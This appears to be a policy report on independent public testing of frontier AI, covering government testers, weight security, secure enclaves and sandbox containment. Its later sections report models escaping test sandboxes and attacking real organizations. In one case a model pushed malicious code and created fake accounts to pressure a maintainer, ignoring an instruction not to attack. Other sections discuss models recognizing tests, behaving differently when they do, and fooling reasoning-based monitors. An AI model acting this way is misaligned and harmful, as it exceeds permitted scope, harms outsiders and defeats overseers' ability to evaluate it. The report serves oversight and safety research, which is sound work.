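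Security can partly explain why the center treats American and Chinese models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so a report on it gives away less than a report on an unreleased model would. But security is a weaker reason for not publishing reports on American models already on the market. Publishing reports on only one country's models can also mislead readers, even when every report is accurate. If CAISI tested ten American and ten Chinese models, found serious faults in three of each, and published only the Chinese results, readers would learn about the faults in the Chinese models but not those in the American ones.

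CAISI also has an official interest in how American companies look. According to NIST, its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. This doesn't make its findings false, and some are favorable to Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, says the model may resist some attacks better than other downloadable Chinese models do. But a report on a serious flaw in an American model could give foreign regulators an argument for regulation that CAISI's staff are supposed to oppose.

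Officials can also ignore a tester without silencing it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took it offline in June, and that the center's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The decision still came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and Cabinet members, and the tests appear to have had little influence. Some people ABC News quoted think that closer ties to the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Others fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because the same officials would decide how much money to request and what to publish.

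### The unpublished testing framework

The White House has also kept its rules for testing secret. On August 4, 2026, it held staff-level meetings with companies about the voluntary framework the executive order called for. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) adds that staff from chipmaker Nvidia took part and that only participating companies would see the details.

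The order requires the benchmarking process for hacking to be classified, but it doesn't require the framework to be either classified or published. Axios expected the framework to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, staff who might leak or steal a model, and intellectual property. Some of these details, such as how the government guards a model, could help an attacker. Knowing how a company applies, how long a review takes, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result seems much less likely to help one. The White House declined to comment to Axios.

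Secrecy also favors companies that have already read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A large developer can plan a launch around the government's schedule, while a smaller one may not know whether the framework covers its model.

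By the time CBS News reported on the hidden framework in September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that criticized the secrecy, had sued several agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records but exempts classified material and trade secrets. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office later sent the nonprofit a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

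Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to run that office while the nominee for the permanent job seeks Senate confirmation, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on November 23 in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Clayton, who also has AI duties for the president, would therefore oversee both the intelligence agencies and the office that refused to release the documents, leaving fewer officials in a position to object to the secrecy.

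Congress has few ways to make up for this. Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for lawmakers or give a role to GAO, the congressional auditor. Either measure would let someone outside the executive branch check whether the government treats similar models alike, without revealing test questions.

### Protections and their limits

Proposals for an independent public tester usually include a director with a fixed term, several years of guaranteed funding, a legal duty to publish, and some separation from whoever writes the standards. American and British experience suggests that none of these is enough by itself to keep a tester independent.

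| Protection | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The US commissioner of labor statistics serves four years | President Trump fired the commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report |
| Multi-year funding | Proposed for CAISI+ | Officials could still stop the center from publishing |
| Duty to report | The Pentagon's test office reports yearly to Congress | Since 2022 the public edition has left out some details |
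| Standard-setter separate from tester | Britain's planned construction regulator | Manufacturers would still pay the laboratories |

A fixed term gives a tester's head little protection if the president can end it early. The head of GAO has much stronger protection, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. A tester inside GAO could have similar protection, but it could not have the power to block a model's release, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. That limit would be acceptable under plans such as OpenAI's, in which the tester only reports and the developer decides whether to release the model.

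CAISI's funding is small and insecure. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, which is the usually cited $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A multi-year appropriation would let the center hire people knowing it could pay them the next year. As of September 30, NIST (2026) listed its frontier assessment team as not hiring. But money would not have saved the Pentagon's test office, which lost its staff on the defense secretary's order. A law could require the government to warn Congress before making such cuts, as NASA must before charging wind tunnel users the full cost.

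A duty to publish would address CAISI's problem most directly, if the law specified what to publish. A short public record could list the model and version, the test dates, the type of access, the token limit and the overall result. Congress and GAO could see the sensitive details. If a flaw was still dangerous, the tester could delay the public record until the developer had fixed it, up to a set limit such as 90 days. The public could also see from these records when CAISI had stopped testing a company's models.

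Separating the people who write standards from those who run tests is harder for a small agency. BRE helped develop the fire test it sold to manufacturers, and it also advised the government on fire safety. CAISI combines similar roles. According to NIST, one team develops guidelines for the industry and manages agreements with developers, while another team in the same center tests their models. A director who needs a company's signature on a new agreement has a reason to judge its latest model leniently. CAISI has so little money that splitting it into two agencies could leave neither with enough experts, but Congress could let the head of testing publish results without the director's approval.

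Moving the whole center would not necessarily help. The House bill to put CAISI into law calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department because they worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth conflicts with safety. The Defense Department does not have that mission, but it is a large customer for AI and has just halved its own test office.

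A second tester under a different government offers some protection against political control. The White House can stop CAISI from publishing, but it cannot give orders to Britain's AISI, which published its results on Mythos Preview. This protection lasts only while American companies keep giving AISI their models, and the reported refusals in September suggest that this access is unreliable.

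## Moving the model to the tester, or the tester to the model

A developer may want its model tested but refuse to let the weights leave its premises. This doesn't matter for black-box tests, because the tester needs only the model's answers. White-box testers need far more data, because they examine the numbers the model computes internally for each token. A model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 numbers in each, at two bytes per number, would produce 2 megabytes per token, or 20 terabytes for a test of 10 million tokens. Sending all this to the tester would be slow, and a thief could hide a copy of the weights in that much data. It makes more sense to run the analysis on the same machines as the model.

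If those machines belong to the tester, the developer has to copy the weights to them, which creates another place they can be stolen from. RAND (2024) warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that one poorly protected copy can undo good security everywhere else. If, for illustration, the developer's own site has a 2% chance each year of losing the weights to a thief, adding an equally secure second site raises the total risk to about 4%. Adding a site with a 20% chance raises it to about 22%, even though the developer's own site is as secure as before.

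There are four main ways to arrange a test, and each requires the two sides to reveal and trust different things.

| Arrangement | Developer reveals | Tester reveals | What each must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The model's answers | Every question | Developer: the tester won't misuse its access. Tester: the developer won't exploit the questions and is running the right model |
| Tester at the developer's site | Internal systems, documents and research ideas | Questions, methods and lines of inquiry | Developer: the tester's discretion. Tester: the developer's machines and records |
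| Weights copied to a government facility | The weights and the code that runs them | Little or nothing | Developer: the facility's security and staff. Tester: the developer delivered the right model |
| Shared secure enclave | Only the results both sides agree to release, and most of its code | Most of its code, but not its questions | Both: the chip maker, the cloud company and the enclave's software. Tester: the developer uploaded the right model |

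### Remote queries and work on site

With remote queries, the tester sends questions through the developer's API, and the developer's servers have to read them to answer. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the tester cannot check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

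The developer can also offer some white-box tools remotely. These tools run on the developer's servers and return only their results, so the weights stay there. Charnock and colleagues recommend this as one way to give testers deeper access safely. But someone has to build each tool beforehand, and a tester who notices something odd may need one that doesn't exist yet.

An embedded tester, who works on company machines at the developer's site, can improvise more easily. The weights are also fairly safe, because the developer can check what leaves the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, points out that weights can fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and they are hard to smuggle out unnoticed.

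Ideas are much easier to take. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of a company's research methods. Searching a tester's laptop at the door doesn't prevent this. Testers reveal information too, because a company that logs every file they open can work out what they suspect.

### Copying the weights to a government facility

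Under this arrangement, the developer encrypts the weights and delivers them with the software needed to run them. The facility's staff load the model onto their own machines and run whatever tests they like, including classified ones. When they finish, they delete the model. The developer learns nothing about the test questions unless the testers share them.

Developers have been reluctant to give outside evaluators unprotected copies of frontier weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues wrote in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they knew of no evaluator that had received one in order to keep its test secret. If a shared facility held models from all five developers that have agreements with CAISI, a single break-in could also expose all five developers' models.

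The European Transonic Windtunnel in Cologne, Germany, has a similar problem because rival aircraft makers use it. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom set it up together. It blows cold, pressurized nitrogen over small aircraft models so that the flow matches that around a full-size airliner. Each customer prepares its model on a movable cart in a separate locked area, moves the cart into the tunnel for the test, and takes the model away afterward. This lets competitors share the tunnel without seeing each other's designs.

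An AI facility could copy much of this by giving each developer separate machines and a locked room, assigning different staff to rival companies, and wiping the machines between tests. But a developer that gets its disk back cannot tell whether someone copied the files first, so it has less assurance than an aircraft maker that sees its physical model back in the crate.

A leak would also do more damage. A competitor with photographs of a new wing still has to design, build and certify an aircraft around it, which takes years. Someone who stole a model's weights and had enough processors could use the model the same day, without safeguards or monitoring.

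### What the highest security level demands

RAND's 2024 report grouped attackers by skill and resources and described the protection needed against each group. Many governments and companies now use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to discuss how well a site protects model weights. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defense |
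|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access, software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
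| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

An SL5 site keeps weights on a network with no outside connection unless the weights are in commercial use. Guards routinely inspect devices, and the site disables most communication at the hardware level. Equipment and software must come from the organization itself or an extremely reliable supplier. The model's response time must stay constant, because a spy could use small variations to learn something about how the model works.

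These levels reflect expert judgment, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

They also argued about limits on outgoing data, which would affect testing. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte per second. The model could still send out its answers, since even a hundred processors writing text produce less than that. A thief would need about 23 days to get the weights out. But the 20 terabytes from the white-box test above would take more than seven months to send out, so the testers would have to do their analysis inside and take out only a summary.

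### How close anyone is to SL5

Companies don't publish their security levels. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wrote in a 2026 set of recommendations that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced, state-backed attackers from stealing their weights.

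Government sites are not ready either. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. A developer may therefore have a good reason to refuse to send its weights to a government laboratory, even if its own security is also too weak. On October 1, 2026, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do.

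The outlook for SL5 has improved since 2024, when RAND wrote that it was "currently not possible". In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for an SL5 site that would run finished models but not train new ones, and said it could be built with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as intended. Somebody still has to complete the detailed design and build a prototype.

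The design also suits some users better than others. RAND accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry in exchange for security. An emergency service that asks a model the same kinds of question every day could work within these limits. But testers change their software constantly, often in response to what they have just found, so an SL5 laboratory would need a quick way to approve new tests or it would waste much of its time with the model.

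IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Even the small version would cost about four or five times CAISI's yearly budget. IFP suggests that AI companies, chipmakers or cloud companies could donate the hardware. Nevo would also start with small prototypes, but expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own the facilities and run them through public-private partnerships, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

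Several groups are working on AI security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies and national security officials, are developing a technical plan and a standard. A British research program on protecting model weights, described in the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, includes AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. NIST has drafted a security analysis of AI data centers, but it is voluntary and meant to prepare for later guidelines, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. None of these efforts yet gives a developer a public site to which it could safely send its best model.

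### Keeping both sides' secrets in an enclave

A secure enclave could reduce the need to trust the site. It is a protected computing environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check from this that the enclave is genuine and nobody has changed the software.

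Trask, Messing and colleagues use this to let a developer and a tester combine a secret model with secret questions:

1. The developer describes how to send requests to the model, or provides a fake version, so the tester can write a test without seeing the real one.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It gets no special access, but it can switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides check the signed fingerprint against the software they expect.
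4. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them, and shuts down.

An enclave's security depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not working together to break it. It also depends on good engineering. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a chip's activity.

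### What the trials have shown

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this kind of work, has been testing related methods for several years. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes OpenMined's 2023 project with the video platform Dailymotion, which let outside researchers study the platform through privacy-preserving software.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They put GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, in an enclave with five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, but the computing took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the test and approving it, even though everyone was on the same call. The trial was a useful rehearsal, but neither the model nor the data was secret.

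The first trial with real secrets took place in August 2026. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In Google's own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say they hope other companies will adopt the method.

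Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that the testers still had to take a lot on trust. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted the test anyway. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm what was in it. Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that checked the enclave's signature. A tester worried about Google in particular would want someone else to run at least the signature check.

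The trial used a single Nvidia H100 processor and one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need many processors working together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model.

Speed is less of a problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which the enclave cut output by 2.9% when the processor handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. At those rates, the set of week-long tasks that would take 36 days on 128 ordinary processors would take 37 to 43 days with the enclave.

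A tester also cannot tell from an enclave alone whether the developer uploaded the model it plans to sell. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, but the tester would need to compare it with the model that customers later use. Cryptographic proofs could help by letting the developer publish a cryptographic commitment to one set of weights, then prove that each answer came from those weights without revealing them. This would also remove the need to trust the chip maker.

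The proofs are still far too slow for long tests. *FlashProve-Next* reports that an earlier system needed about 72 times the normal processing time to prove how a 400-billion-parameter model had handled a prompt. If the same ratio applied to everything an agent reads and writes, the 36-day test would take about seven years. For now, proofs are better suited to spot-checking a few answers.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities that followed a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers and testers have implemented. The contributors think closing it requires a lot of engineering and decisions about how much access each kind of evaluation needs. CAISI has also become involved since the 2024 trial. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined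 to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing when the model, data or questions must stay confidential.

Even a perfect enclave would leave the developer with considerable power over the test. Both sides have to approve the code, so the developer can refuse a test it dislikes. If it is also the host, it can switch the enclave off halfway through. If a public facility hosted the enclave instead, the government would control the machines, and the developer would not have to trust the facility's staff with readable weights. But the developer could still withhold its approval, unless the law or a prior agreement limited its grounds for refusing.

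## Keeping models contained and tests realistic

A sandbox protects the outside world from the model being tested, whereas encryption and locked rooms protect the model from thieves. In 2026, models escaped from tests run by both private and public operators and attacked real targets.

### Tests that reached real targets

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face in which its models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems.

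Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, had supplied the environment in all three cases. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database of the company's production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

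Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 and the same partner's tests. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR to review. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company disclosed the fourth case on September 9.

AISI had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately left on. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

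| | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the sandbox | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic | Anthropic | AISI |
| Why the model could get out | Internet access left on by mistake | Internet access left on by mistake | Internet access left on by choice |
| When it happened | April 2026 or later | January 2026 | July 25–28, 2026 |
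| Who noticed, and when | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Anthropic, August | AISI's security team, July 28 |
| When the operator disclosed it | July 30 | September 9 | August 4 |

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026).

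### What ownership explains

Neither a company nor a government body prevented these failures, but there are too few cases to show which is safer. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%, whereas Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006. These figures are hard to compare because AISI's comes from one very hard challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's covers many tests and models.

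Anthropic and Irregular divided responsibility for the test, and neither checked that the machines were offline. A shared public facility could easily have the same problem if the government ran the machines, a nonprofit wrote the tasks and a developer supplied the model.

AISI built and ran everything itself, so it had no partner to misunderstand. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and its mistake was not reconsidering this quickly enough as models improved. It had already had a warning from a different hacking test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve. AISI reported that a model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

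AISI noticed its July incident within three days, while Anthropic took up to seven months. AISI was partly lucky. Nobody was watching the test itself, but the agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it. Testers can't rely on victims to notice attacks either. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's first report, the two it had reached had not noticed the attacks.

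Both operators also investigated their own incidents first. A developer has an incentive to blame the sandbox rather than the model it sells, and a tester has the opposite incentive. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that their targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. In its report, AISI admitted from the start that its own choices had partly enabled the behavior. Both have since arranged for METR to review their incidents, which is a better safeguard than relying on either operator's own account.

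### The drawbacks of a sealed sandbox

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, and the same is probably true of AISI's. Sealing the sandbox is therefore the obvious remedy, although OpenAI's models showed that a capable agent may still find a way out.

Real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model that cannot do so in a test may perform worse than it would for a criminal. A sealed network can also look artificial, and a model that detects this may change its behavior.

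An unconvincing sandbox can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two suspicions a model might have. If it thinks its targets are fake, it may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it would in real use.

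Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. To find out how much this mattered, the AISI researchers replayed the incident with a simulator that made up realistic responses from outside websites, so nothing reached the internet. They also edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, even though it usually agreed, when asked separately, that the attack would harm someone real. When the researchers then added an instruction not to attack to the notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

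A more convincing test environment would therefore not have been enough to make this model careful. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A simulator is one compromise between an open sandbox and a sealed one, but some models recognize that it is a simulation. In a larger set of simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in less than 10%. Simulators are still useful for most of these models but may not be for their successors.

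Testers can also let an agent connect only to approved sites, which is probably the best option when a test needs the internet. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Testers have to choose the sites carefully, though. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 did its damage through a public software registry, which an agent might need for downloading tools. A tester would have to allow downloads from such a site but block uploads.

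### How often models suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mythos 5 had raised this possibility in only 2% of runs in AISI's earlier simulated hacking challenges. However, a model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and a model that does believe it is in a test may still behave normally.

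Models are generally getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of records from tests and ordinary use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores indicate what models can recognize, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

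A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal processing of six models and found that it differed between test prompts and real prompts in every one.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable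 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that findings about older models may not apply to newer ones.

The uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. These newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models were safer or only better at recognizing the test.

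Anthropic built its own simulation based on its incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about 30%. Anthropic's and AISI's simulations differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who saw only AISI's figures might think the problem had almost disappeared.

Testers need to know how a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the dangerous behavior will appear in only 0.4% of them, and a tester who does 100 runs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, the same tester should see about ten dangerous runs.

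Developers don't always publish enough to tell these cases apart. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behavior changed. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

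### Why a standard environment is easy to recognize

Running every model through the same environment would let a public facility compare scores, but it would also make the environment easier for models to recognize. The machine names and the style of the tasks would become familiar, and anything the facility published about them could end up in the next model's training data. Volkswagen's software could recognize the official emissions test because the test was always the same.

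In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent found enough information in the sandbox to identify AISI by name, work out who one of the human operators was, and reconstruct a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Li and colleagues recommend that testers report how recognizable a benchmark is when they publish its results. A public facility could do this for each model and retire environments that models recognize too easily. It could also change the names, files, network and story in every round while keeping the scoring rules and token limits the same. This would make scores from different rounds less comparable, but the facility could run a few old tasks alongside the new ones to measure the difference.

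Developers can more easily make tests realistic because they hold records of how people use their models. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. This does not fully solve the problem, because Li and colleagues found that conversations still carried signs of which model had originally taken part, even after they had removed and regenerated the last nine messages. But a public laboratory without these records would have to use conversations people had made public, which may not resemble the developer's traffic.

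Researchers can also try to switch off a model's recognition of the test. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. An outside tester would need white-box access to do this. Testers using a public sandbox would therefore still depend on the developer for the access and data that make tests more realistic.

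### Who can stop a test

The US military's rocket ranges have long had a safety officer who can destroy a rocket that leaves its approved path. The officer works for the range, not for the company or agency launching it, which keeps the decision away from people who badly want the launch to succeed. The range also reviews the flight plan beforehand. Many rockets now carry software that can end the flight automatically, using rules agreed before launch.

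Nobody had an equivalent role in Anthropic's incidents. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person or monitor stopped it. AISI's security team came closer to filling that role. It raised the alarm, and the institute ended every run within an hour of that, but the agents had already been misbehaving for up to three days.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the new practices it expects from outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

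- **Before the test:** check that the sandbox is offline, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution.
- **In the prompt:** tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction that still applies if the connection turns out to work, whereas "You do not have internet access" may simply be false.
- **During the test:** run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

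These practices would probably have prevented or shortened most of the incidents. However, the organization running the test would usually also run the monitor. Testers want to find out how far a model can get, often before a deadline, so they have a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

A closer equivalent to range safety would give someone who does not need a test's results the power to stop it. A public facility could have a safety office that approves each setup and does not report to the testing team. A developer could give the job to its security staff and also let an embedded outside assessor stop tests. Small nonprofits would struggle to employ someone for this role, which is a good reason for them to share a facility that does.

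Software would have to make the first decision about whether to intervene, because an agent can do a lot of damage while a person is reading an alert. The software should judge what the agent does and give little weight to the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its targets were simulated. A model's reasoning is much less likely to defeat a rule that ends the run when an agent contacts an unapproved address. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in all the main incidents.

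False alarms would be a fairly cheap nuisance. If the software wrongly stopped 5% of the 200 week-long attempts described earlier, testers would have to repeat ten of them, which would cost about $4,000 in computing. When the alarm is justified, the tester should report the stopped run along with the model's score, because an attempt to leave the sandbox is an important result.

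## Who should hold the test questions

After a test, the tester can wipe the sandbox and reuse the machines, but the questions are harder to reuse because anyone who sees them can copy them. Once a copy gets into a model's training data, the test measures memory instead of skill. Testers therefore keep some questions secret, in what they call a held-out test set.

Even a partial leak can distort a score and, unlike the theft of a processor, may leave no trace. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a 300-question test without having seen any answers, but it has memorized the answers to 100 of the questions. It will get those 100 right, plus 40% of the other 200, and score 60%.

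Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent covers the steps where amateurs get stuck, and its answer key explains how to get past them.

Test questions become less useful over time even if nobody leaks them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in tests of potentially dangerous biology were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mostly on the difficult tasks. Whoever holds the questions therefore has to keep writing new ones.

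### What the government holds

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July 2026, accepts data and models from outsiders. A data provider submits a task and a dataset that isn't available elsewhere, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on data it has never seen. NIST presents itself as a neutral host and plans to eventually offer hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

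According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the program posts the results of every submitted system along with the name of the organization that submitted it. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that enters can't hide a bad score.

The first three tests have little to do with AI safety. Models have to interpret measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), check whether software has correctly identified variations in a human genome, and decide whether video frames show a public emergency. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one example model. Its average error rate on the 10,000 genome questions was 56%, slightly worse than random guessing.

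The program is also unsuitable for the most dangerous questions. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. Questions based on classified weapons research need to be held somewhere more secure.

The classified hacking benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created is at the other extreme, because developers may never learn their results. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that a developer can decline to share its model early but cannot decline the label of "covered frontier model". The NSA decides which models get that label through what Koopman calls "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted by Breaking Defense (2026)).

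| Test set | Who writes the questions | Who can see them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Outside data providers, working with NIST | The provider and NIST | Each named model's scores |
| Classified hacking benchmark | NSA, with other agencies | Officials with clearance | Nothing, unless officials choose to tell |
| DualChem | Chemists working with Scale, on a scope that government experts helped set | Scale, which keeps the data held out | Scores and general findings |
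| FrontierMath | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI | Epoch AI and, for much of it, OpenAI | Scores and twelve sample problems |
| A developer's internal tests | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes |

### Questions written by companies

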